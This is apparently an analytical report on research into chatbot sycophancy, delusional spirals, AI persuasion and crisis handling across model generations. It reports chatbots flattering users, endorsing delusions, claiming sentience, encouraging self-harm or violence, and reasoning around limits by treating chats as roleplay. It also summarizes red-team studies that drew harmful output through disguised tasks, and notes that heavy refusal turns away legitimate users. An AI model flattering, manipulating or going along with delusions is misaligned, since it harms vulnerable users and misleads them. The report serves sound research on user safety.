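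The experiments on users are more informative. Three of them had 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's verdict on their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified.

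| Effect of flattering answers, compared with critical ones | First imagined conflict study | Second imagined conflict study | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make repairs | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, but one short conversation still changed what people said they would do about a real relationship. Neither a warm, human-like tone nor telling people that the answer came from an AI changed these effects, so labeling answers as AI-generated would probably not protect users.

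The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group that got even-handed advice or went without advice. Half the participants got advice from a flattering chatbot and the other half from a critical one. If the critical chatbot influenced people as much as the flattering one, but in the opposite direction, flattery accounts for only half of each difference between the groups.

People preferred the flattering model. In the live chats, according to Cheng and colleagues, participants who got flattering answers rated their quality 9% higher, trusted the model 8% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They described the model as fair and objective about as often as participants who used the critical version, so few seem to have noticed the flattery. Training a model on such ratings will make it more flattering. However, the experiments did not offer tactful honesty,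 which users might prefer to flattery.

Both versions in the live chats were GPT-4o, with the same knowledge and skills. A difference in instructions alone changed how willing people were to apologize.

### How a perfectly rational user could spiral

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's statements of a false belief over a long conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens only to people who reason badly. It uses a mathematical model of a user who is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who revises their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

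The user in the model wonders whether vaccines are safe (*H* = 1) or dangerous (*H* = 0). They are in fact safe, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure of danger, she voices that worry 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives *k* = 2 new reports, each either reassuring or worrying. A report has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring if vaccines are safe and a 2/5 chance if they are dangerous.
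3. The chatbot tells her about one report. With probability π, it flatters her by choosing, or inventing, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise, it picks a report at random and describes it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Suppose she voices the worry and the chatbot describes a worrying report. The chance of a worrying report is 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe, so by Bayes' rule:

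P(dangerous, given a worrying report) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The first worrying report raises the user's belief in danger from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to voice the worry in the next round, which gives a flattering chatbot another chance to confirm it. A second worrying report raises her belief to 69%. Each worrying report multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Her belief passes 99% once she has heard 12 more worrying reports than reassuring ones.

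Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the simulated user became 99% sure of the false belief within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π, from 0 (never flatters) to 1 (always). Bad luck alone can mislead the user even if the chatbot never flatters, but the chance is below 0.8% by the standard formula for a random walk. They then tested two remedies. In one, the chatbot could select reports but not invent them. In the other, the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering her and tried to work out how often.

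| User | Chatbot | How often she spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the chatbot | Can invent reports | Rises with π to 50% when it always flatters |
| Trusts the chatbot | Only true reports | Less often, but still rises with π |
| Knows it may flatter | Can invent reports | Much less often; clearly raised when π is 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Knows it may flatter | Only true reports | Less often than if she trusted it; clearly raised from π = 0.2 |

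Even true reports can mislead her. Since vaccines are safe, 40% of reports are worrying. When she voices worry, a chatbot that always flatters needs only one worrying report out of two to satisfy her, and it has one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she voices confidence, she hears a worrying report only if both are worrying, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). If her belief in danger is *q*, the share of worrying reports she hears is 0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*), which passes one half when *q* is about 0.71. Beyond that point, her belief tends to climb.

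A user who knows that a chatbot may flatter her fares worst when it does so only some of the time. If it invents support for nearly everything she says, she notices and stops listening, but if it does so less often, she has reason to keep trusting it. Flattery is harder for her to detect when the chatbot chooses true facts that support her views than when it makes facts up. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that measured sycophancy rates between 50% and 70% in several leading models.

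The result depends on the chatbot fitting its reply to the user's last opinion. When Chandra and colleagues replaced flattery with random made-up claims, the trusting user spiraled less often at every π above 0. The result also depends on the user treating every report as new, independent evidence.

Two other assumptions make spirals more common in the model than they would be in life. First, the simulated user hears from nobody but the chatbot for 100 rounds. One opinion from a doctor she trusted to be right 99 times in 100 could cancel 11 worrying reports. Second, she starts undecided. If she began 99% sure that vaccines were safe, she would need a surplus of 23 worrying reports instead of 12. Few people start out 50% sure that they have discovered faster-than-light travel. The simulations therefore prove that a rational person could spiral, but they can't be used to predict how many real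 users will.

### Real spirals, and the same users with different models

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. An AI model labeled the messages, and on a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

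Over 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic according to the paper's introduction, and over 70% according to its main chart. Both figures overstate the sycophancy because they include messages that merely summarized what the user had said. But in 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. For instance, they told one user that an insight would become intellectual property worth billions.

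The feedback loop that drives the Bayesian model also appears in the logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The Bayesian model leaves out affection, because its user responds only to evidence. All 19 people in the logs expressed affection for the chatbot, which can keep someone in a conversation whose evidence they might otherwise doubt.

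The chatbots sometimes failed in emergencies. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, they discouraged it or pointed to help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted it 9.9% of the time. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often they encouraged violence in response to 82 messages about it. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge.

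Moore and colleagues calculated these percentages only from logs with signs of delusion, and they had no logs from unharmed users for comparison. If GPT-4o flattered everyone this much, its flattery alone would not explain why these 19 people came to harm. The logs also cannot show whether another model would have treated the same people better.

Aquilina and colleagues tested six models with the same simulated users. They based 30 fictional people on 40 reported cases and had another AI model play them. Each person had one set of conversations in which their distress was tied to a delusion, such as having a divine mission, and a matching set with the same distress but no delusion. By the end of every conversation, the user was talking about self-harm, suicide or harming others.

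Therapists advise acknowledging a deluded person's distress without endorsing the delusion. Aquilina and colleagues therefore looked at answers that validated a deluded user's feelings, and called them unsafe if they also went along with the delusion or enabled harm. For the four open models, which anyone can download, 73% to 81% of these answers were unsafe, compared with under 5% for the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard is strict, since an answer that ignored the delusion and carried on also counted as unsafe, but it was the same for every model.

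When the user was not deluded, only 28% to 38% of the open models' validating answers were unsafe. When Aquilina and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's distress during the crisis, they recognized it in at least 88% of turns, even when the user was deluded. Yet one of them, OLMo-3-7B, had little propensity to act on the distress it could recognize. It suggested getting help in only 8.3% of crisis turns when the user was deluded, compared with 37.2% when the user was not.

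The proprietary models were also more capable than the open ones, so the gap between them does not prove that training matters more than capability. But size alone explains little. In the crisis phase of conversations involving a delusion, Llama-3.1-8B suggested getting help in 49% of turns and Qwen3-30B in only 6%, although Qwen3-30B has more parameters in total (it uses only some of them at a time). Within the Llama family, the larger model did better, at 71%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that developers trained the proprietary models on examples that reward comforting a person without endorsing the belief.

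The open models also went along with delusions less often when the researchers told them to check for delusions and plan a suitable reply before answering. Telling them to check only for distress did not have this effect.

### Persuasion

A sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean, while a persuasive one can move them toward a position someone else has chosen. We might expect capability to matter more for persuasion than for sycophancy.

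Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

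Larger models were more persuasive, but other changes had similar or greater effects.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much computing power for the initial training | +1.6 |
| 100 times as much (projected) | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, for open models | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
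| Information about the individual user | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, matching the gain from that retraining would take about 160 times as much computing power. The effect of scale was clear only among open models that the researchers had given the same later training. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase was 0.3 points, and the true gain could plausibly be zero.

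Inexpensive methods can also make a weak model persuasive. Using a reward model to choose among its replies raised the small Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive models worked by making more claims that sounded like facts, but their claims were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less likely to be accurate than those of the August 2024 version. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims and did not seem to add to the persuasion. When a large Llama model was told to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

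A follow-up supports this explanation, though it was not designed to retest the effect of model size. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched newer models against people in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the models' average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and they did no better than debaters who had practiced against them.

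People could rarely tell a persuader's true claims from false ones. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up. But the persuasive effect mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again, typically ten months later.

All these models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments measure how well they can persuade, not how likely they are to try without being told. The results are a better guide to the danger from a campaign or scammer who tells a chatbot to persuade people than to the danger of asking an ordinary chatbot about a tax proposal.

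### How much of the influence comes from capability

Whether a chatbot flatters users or encourages their delusions depends far more on how developers train and instruct it than on how capable it is. A weak model can flatter well enough to do harm, and a single model can flatter or criticize depending on its instructions. Capability contributes more to persuasion than to these behaviors, but one round of retraining still increased GPT-4o's persuasiveness by more than Hackenburg and colleagues project from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

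However, greater capability can make a bad tendency more effective. In the Bayesian model, a simple measure of capability is *k*, the number of reports the chatbot can choose from. A chatbot that flatters the user but tells only the truth can find a worrying report 64% of the time when it has two to choose from, 92% with five, and 99% with ten. A chatbot that has more information can therefore nearly always find something true to support a false belief. The larger choice does the user no harm if the chatbot picks its reports impartially.

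If two chatbots flatter equally often, the more capable one is probably more dangerous for a user who is starting to believe something false. But developers retrain each new model, and a more capable model may flatter users more or less than its predecessor did.

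## Older and newer models compared on the same conversations

Researchers can test whether newer chatbots treat people better or worse by giving old and new models the same conversations and comparing the replies. In ordinary use, the people and their questions change along with the model. Using the same conversations removes that difference and isolates one factor in the formula for expected harm, the chance of a bad response. Newer models are generally more capable than the ones they replace, so this is also the most direct test of the claim that more capable AI is usually more dangerous to its users.

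### The same simulated users for 77 models

The largest comparison of this kind came out in August 2026. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. These users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants that eight companies had released between May 2024 and July 2026. To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats about mental health and sent Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the chats themselves. Automated judges checked each conversation for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

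GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely than the older ones to help users reach another person for support.

Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so 82% is not the rate at which any chatbot feeds delusions among its real users. The models can still be compared with each other because they all faced the same cases. Rates among the newest models differ by a factor of 18, and someone who picks a recent model could still get one that reinforces delusions in a third of such conversations.

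Most researchers test models through the interface that companies sell to software developers, while most people use an app. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from banners that point users to crisis services, the apps were not generally safer. Tests through the developer interface may therefore be a reasonable guide to how current apps reply. Transluce could not make the same check for GPT-4o and the other older models, because their developers had already removed them from the apps. We are therefore less certain how much the apps improved than how much the models did.

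### Requests that hide a crisis

Newer models respond well when a user is openly in crisis, but they do worse when the signs of crisis appear within a request for help with a task. For example, they still help with fiction about suicide when details in the conversation suggest that the user is writing about themselves. They rarely gave practical help with preparing for death, and when they did, it was mostly with similar tasks, such as writing farewell notes to loved ones.

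In Axios' *Study*, a news report on the evaluation, Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says that models are not good at detecting such cases and that "they'll still help with the task". During the research, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. Axios also reports that models increasingly mix helpful and harmful behavior in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the note anyway. Older models more often wrote the note without the advice. Adding the advice is progress, but a reply that also contains the note would still pass a test that only checks for mention of a hotline.

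Greater capability does little to prevent this failure and could make it worse. A model needs some skill to detect that a story is autobiographical, but the same skill also lets it write a more moving story. Whether that skill helps the user depends on what the developer has trained the model to do when it detects this.

### Real conversations, replayed

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat logs from 18 of the 19 people in the earlier study of delusional spirals, because simulated users may not talk as real people do.

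They cut the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 589 of them. The test replays each stretch:

1. The model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply.
2. GPT-5.1, acting as the judge, scores the reply for a behavior such as endorsing a delusion.
3. The researchers discard the new reply, restore the one the user really received, and move on to the user's next message.

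Every model therefore answers identical prompts. The price is that no model can change the course of a conversation, for better or worse.

The table lists four OpenAI models in order of release. The first column of results averages four behaviors, including claims to be sentient and exaggerated claims about the model's abilities. Each of the other columns covers one behavior, in conversations where the original chatbot had shown that behavior.

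| Model version | Delusional behaviors, average | Endorsed a delusion | Used metaphysical themes | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 32.3% | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 50.3% | 36.7% | 80.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | About 49% | 32.1% | 80.8% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 15.6% | 1.2% | 41.1% | 70.0% |

Tests up to 2025 gave good evidence that OpenAI's chatbots were getting worse as they advanced, but a year later the trend had reversed. GPT-5.4's average of 15.6% makes it look worse than it is, because most of that figure comes from metaphysical talk. GPT-5.4 endorsed the user's delusion in about one reply in 80, compared with more than one in three for GPT-4o.

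### What the replay can and cannot measure

Moore and colleagues chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote about 64% of the original replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it showed delusional behaviors in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. Part of the drop is regression to the mean. A chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, so if researchers select conversations where it did badly, a rerun will usually look better. The original chatbots may also have had memories and hidden instructions that were missing from the rerun. Doing better than the original transcripts is therefore weak evidence that a new model has improved. A fair comparison needs reruns of both the older and newer models, as in the table.

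The selection may still be unfair to GPT-4o, since it was the model that had gone wrong in many of these conversations. But GPT-4.1 did almost as badly, and it wrote few if any of the original conversations whose model was identified. So the rise after GPT-4 Turbo is probably real, though it may be smaller than it looks.

The bias could make newer models look either better or worse than they are. A model that would have challenged the user at the start has to continue a conversation in which another chatbot has been agreeing with the user for pages. It may imitate those replies and so look worse than it would in its own conversation.

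The judge is another weak point. It uses the earlier study's labeling method, for which the paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 against human raters, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-5.1 itself, an appendix reports 79.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which is moderate at best. A judge made by OpenAI might also favor replies from OpenAI's models. But the bias would have to be very strong to produce a fall from 36.7% to 1.2%, and GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, got no such benefit.

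With only 18 people in the study, one unusual user could have skewed the results. The researchers repeated their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different person each time, and the direction of the results never changed.

### Size, date and reasoning

Moore and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently better or worse for vulnerable users than smaller ones from the same family. There should be a consistent difference if capability made chatbots better or worse for these users. GPT-5.4 Mini showed delusional behaviors in 11.2% of replies, compared with 18.0% for the smaller Nano and 15.6% for the full model. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a personal bond with users or expressed affection for them about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on delusions than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

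The small Qwen3.5-9B gave far fewer delusional replies than a model from the same family with about 40 times as many parameters, but it discouraged self-harm or violence only 5.0% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A model that engages little with what the user says will seldom reinforce a delusion or help the user.

Release date was also a poor predictor of how often a model endorsed delusions. Between versions 2.5 and 3.1, Gemini Pro's endorsement rate fell from 59.8% to 32.1%, while Flash-Lite's rose from 47.7% to 61.9%. Grok 4.20, released in the same month as GPT-5.4, endorsed delusions in 62.3% of replies. These results are worse than Transluce's, partly because the replays begin deep inside a spiral and partly because Transluce's newest models came out several months later. In both sets of results, GPT-4o did badly and some later models did far better.

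Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 showed 2.6 percentage points fewer delusional behaviors, which could be due to chance. Qwen publishes its models' reasoning, and Moore and colleagues found that the large Qwen model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or roleplay. In one case it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through the user's love. Transluce found the same loophole with creative writing.

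### Longer conversations

The people in these logs had talked to chatbots for far longer than 20 messages. To see what a longer history does, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the original conversation before each stretch. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when users expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

Each additional 100 messages went with about 4 points more delusional behavior, 6 points more expressions of attachment and 4 points less discouragement of harm, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior. They found no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm. They made the adjustment because a longer history contains more bad replies to copy, and imitation could explain the pattern.

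Short tests therefore understate the risk for the people who talk to chatbots the most. The effect of a long history is one of the more plausible ways for capability to hurt users directly, because 350 earlier messages can only influence a chatbot's replies if it can process them all, which early chatbots could not. But GPT-5.4 with the longer history discouraged self-harm more often than GPT-4o did with the short one, so better training more than offset the effect in this case.

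### A large change without a new generation

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 differ in almost every way, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of capability and training. Comparing GPT-5 before and after a single update comes closer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the version of ChatGPT's default model from August 15, 2025 with the one that replaced it on October 3. In between, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help the model recognize distress, respond with care and guide people toward real-world support.

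OpenAI reports that replies falling short of its standards were 65% to 80% less common in the October version than in the August version. OpenAI wrote the standards and measured its own product against them, so an outsider might have found a smaller improvement. The update was aimed at sensitive conversations and arrived after only seven weeks, without a new generation of model, so a jump in general capability is unlikely to explain a change of that size.

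A company that can remove most bad replies in seven weeks can also bring them back, as OpenAI did by accident when it made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025. A good test result applies only to the version tested, and the company may replace that version without changing the name users see.

### What stronger models can be made to write

Some comparisons find that danger grows with capability. In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when their safety training fails. They gave 23 models tasks that looked like legitimate safety work but led the models to produce harmful material, and collected more than 80,000 pieces of it. They scored each model's output for severity and variety, and compared the scores with the model's rank on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

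More capable models produced more varied harmful material. The correlation was 0.55, where 1 would mean that variety rose exactly in step with capability. Chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than 2% of the time. The correlation between capability and severity was 0.35, which chance would produce about 15% of the time. The data therefore establish only the growth in variety, though Ma and colleagues write that both grow with capability.

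Results are also uneven within one model family. Among five Qwen 3.5 models, the three largest scored well above the two smallest on severity. But a model with 27 billion parameters produced the most severe output, ahead of one with 122 billion, and the second-smallest model scored lower than the smallest.

The instructions also called for varied and challenging cases, so a model that follows instructions well would score higher even if it had no greater tendency to cause harm. HarmProfile measures a model's ability to cause harm, not its tendency to do so. It therefore supports the claim that stronger models are more dangerous when used by someone who wants to harm others, but it is much weaker evidence that they are more dangerous to someone asking for help with a rash.

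### New releases that resisted attackers less well

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found that safety clearly declined from one release to the next. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts, half in text and half including an image, to get models to help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. The researchers sent the prompts to four models and later to the models' successors, and people rated how harmful the answers were. The table gives the share of prompts that drew harmful content, as a range between the rates for the two formats.

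| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 4% to 7% | GPT-5: 26% to 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: under 3% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% to 20% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 63% to 72% | Pixtral Large: 50% to 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 32% to 36% | Qwen Omni: 34% to 35% |

The paper's summary doesn't match these rates. It gives an 8% increase for OpenAI's models, with a slight fall for text prompts, but the paper's reported rate for text prompts rose from 4.3% to 26.2%. It gives a 10% increase for Anthropic's models, but the rates imply a rise of at least 16 percentage points. Both the summary and the rates show the two companies' newer models doing worse, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and 12 rated the newer models' answers, so stricter raters could account for some of the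 rise.

The older GPT and Claude models refused many of the prompts outright, and their successors refused substantially fewer, which probably explains much of the difference. A chatbot that refuses anything suspicious gets an excellent score on a test like this, but it also turns away a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who asks about poison. When a developer reduces such refusals, both ordinary users and attackers get more help. Ford and colleagues measured only the help to attackers, because every prompt in their test was an attack.

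### Flattery that rose and then fell

Flattery is a more relevant danger for ordinary users, and it did not consistently rise or fall across generations of Google's Gemini models. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent eight Gemini models from three generations 350 prompts designed to draw out agreement or praise, for example by stating a false premise or demanding admiration. A judge scored the replies from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastically sycophantic).

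Without special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0, while capability increased throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the order reversed in the next generation.

Telling the models to put truth ahead of agreement lowered their average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger effect than any change of model generation. The worst replies came in response to requests for praise. When a user claimed to have invented a new color, one model called them a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

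The audit has serious weaknesses. Its judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested. Keough, an independent researcher, checked the judge's scores against those of five human raters, but he was one of the five and three others were members of his family. A second judge model, DeepSeek V3, gave somewhat lower scores than the Gemini judge and agreed with it only loosely on individual answers. The exact averages therefore deserve little weight. The poor result for Gemini 2.5 is more believable, because Transluce and DelusionEval, using other prompts and judges, also found that generation unusually willing to go along with users.

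### Kinder advice that is not much safer

The 400 prompts in *HEARSAYBENCH* are closer to everyday requests. Each asks for ordinary help but comes from a fictional person, such as a refugee without papers or a worker who can't leave an employer, whose options are limited in ways they don't mention. The scenarios cover more than 80 regions and draw on human rights reports. A good answer has to infer the limits and work within them, which many models failed to do. For example, when a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device they had found, models suggested contacting the local authorities.

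The benchmark scores each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales. One scale, Capability, measures whether the user could carry out the advice, not what the model can do. The name follows the economist Amartya Sen, who used the word for what a person is really able to do. Stronger models scored much higher on this scale, but safety improved less. From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, the Capability score rose by 0.71 points and the safety score fell by 0.09. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, the safety score rose from 2.59 to 3.08, mostly because the advice was less likely to lead to physical harm. The risk of punishment by the user's family, employer or community changed much less.

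Stronger models were not more dangerous overall. The four weakest models averaged about 2.0 for safety and the other eleven about 2.8. Safety improved with capability, then leveled off around 3, still a poor score for advice to people at risk of arrest or violence.

More troubling is that better models' empathy scores tended to exceed their safety scores by a wider margin. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.76 for appropriate empathy and 3.08 for safety, a gap of 1.68 points, while the gap for the weak GPT-OSS-20B was 0.18. Across the 15 models, this gap had a 0.96 correlation with overall quality. That figure exaggerates the effect, because tone counts toward overall quality, so a higher empathy score raises both. Still, if users check less when an answer sounds caring, a stronger model could do more harm with the same bad advice.

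### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to because they come from different kinds of conversations. Professional attackers got harmful content from GPT-4o on only 4% to 7% of their prompts, far less often than from GPT-5, but GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of conversations with Transluce's simulated users. Refusing a bad request and disagreeing with someone who badly wants agreement are separate tendencies, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse.

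For most users, the tests with vulnerable people are more relevant than the tests with attackers. But the two kinds of test overlap somewhat. A suicidal person who presents a request as fiction is doing what many attackers do, even if they don't mean to trick the model, so weak resistance to attacks can harm some of the users who most need protection.

Even within mental health, results depend on the task. In *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), 12 models acted as therapists for simulated patients. All averaged below 4 out of 6, larger models and reasoning models were not reliably better, and performance fell in longer conversations and with sicker patients. Ten months later, *K-Bench* (2026) concluded that current models can do remarkably well in high-risk conversations, including ones about suicide, domestic violence and drugs, where the danger emerges over as many as 20 turns.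 The later models may well be better, but recognizing an emergency is also easier than providing good therapy, and developers have worked hard on emergencies.

The graders differ too, and so does the evidence that they can be trusted.

| Study | Who wrote to the model | Who graded the replies | Check on the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Real users who came to harm | GPT-5.1 | Kappa of 0.51 with people |
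| *HEARSAYBENCH* | Fictional people with few options | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kappa of 0.81 with people from the regions |
| Keough | A user seeking agreement or praise | Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | Kappa of 0.78 with the author's circle |
| Ma and colleagues | A tester with a disguised task | Two automated scorers | Correlation of 0.41 between the scorers |
| Ford and colleagues | Professional attackers | People | Several ratings per answer |

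Random grading errors tend to hide differences between models. Suppose one model gives bad replies 80% of the time and another 10%, and a judge mislabels one reply in five, whichever model wrote it. The first model's measured rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the second's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, so a gap of 70 points shrinks to 42. Large measured improvements, like those from GPT-4o to the newest models, are therefore unlikely to come from random errors. Random errors can more easily hide or create small differences, such as those between models of different sizes in one family. A judge that systematically prefers one company's style would be a worse problem, and the best protection is to check whether other judges rank the models the same way.

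Everyday conversations have had much less attention than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes this point about mental health tests in general. It presents a benchmark, built with help from more than 80 licensed experts, that covers ordinary stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, includes the benchmark among the company's safety tests. Far more people ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a partner than about a delusional belief, such as having a divine mission. A new model that handled delusions perfectly but took the user's side slightly more often in quarrels could therefore still leave more people worse off, and most of the comparisons between old and new models would not detect it.

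## Safeguards built around the model

Companies surround their models with filters, banners, age checks, alerts and human reviewers, which can keep a bad reply from causing harm. The chance that these safeguards miss a bad reply is another factor in the formula for expected harm. A company can strengthen or neglect most of these safeguards without changing the model.

Adults posing as teenagers tested ChatGPT's protections in the summer of 2026 for *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published that October by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. One tester typed, "I just need to make a plan to end it". OpenAI has described seven safeguards that such a message could trigger, some at the same time.

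| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reply | The message itself | The model refuses to describe methods and suggests help |
| Classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories | Signs of distress or danger | Flags the conversation |
| Routing | Signs of acute distress | Passes the conversation to a model that reasons before it answers |
| Crisis banner | Talk of suicide or self-harm | Shows a hotline number |
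| Teen settings | A stated age under 18, or a prediction that the user is under 18 | Restrict sensitive content and allow parental controls |
| Human review | A flag for serious danger | Trained staff decide whether to alert someone |
| Alert | Serious danger on an account with a linked parent or friend | Asks that person to check in |

### The reply itself

Of all the safeguards, the trained reply depends most on the model. Recent models seldom write something dangerous in an obvious crisis, but they often do too little. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages and decided what a good reply to each should contain. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, 70.3% for pointing to useful help and 46.0% for calming the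 situation.

Even when a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it fell short of a clinician's standard 35.3% of the time by missing at least one recommended step, such as naming the right crisis service. Most of these conversations still gave the user someone to contact. Only 5.5% of them didn't, which is about 2% of all conversations in which the model had recognized the crisis.

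Nix (2026) reported the same pattern in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in *TIME* in October: chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to help. Rein and colleagues tested models outside an app. In an app, a banner might have supplied some of the missing hotline numbers.

The ranking does not follow capability closely. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4% of the weighted criteria, ahead of its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, with 84.9%. Muse Glimmer 30B, which is small for a leading model, came third. Having three Meta models at the top calls for some caution, because most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a large stake in 2025. But a second panel of AI judges produced almost the same order, and another Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, came last. It met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognizing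 a crisis, so some models do fail at the first step.

Models do worse when the danger is less explicit, as Transluce also found. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic in which models handled open talk of suicide better than signs of an eating disorder, which users may present as dieting or discipline. Common Sense Media (2025) found a similar contrast in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI.

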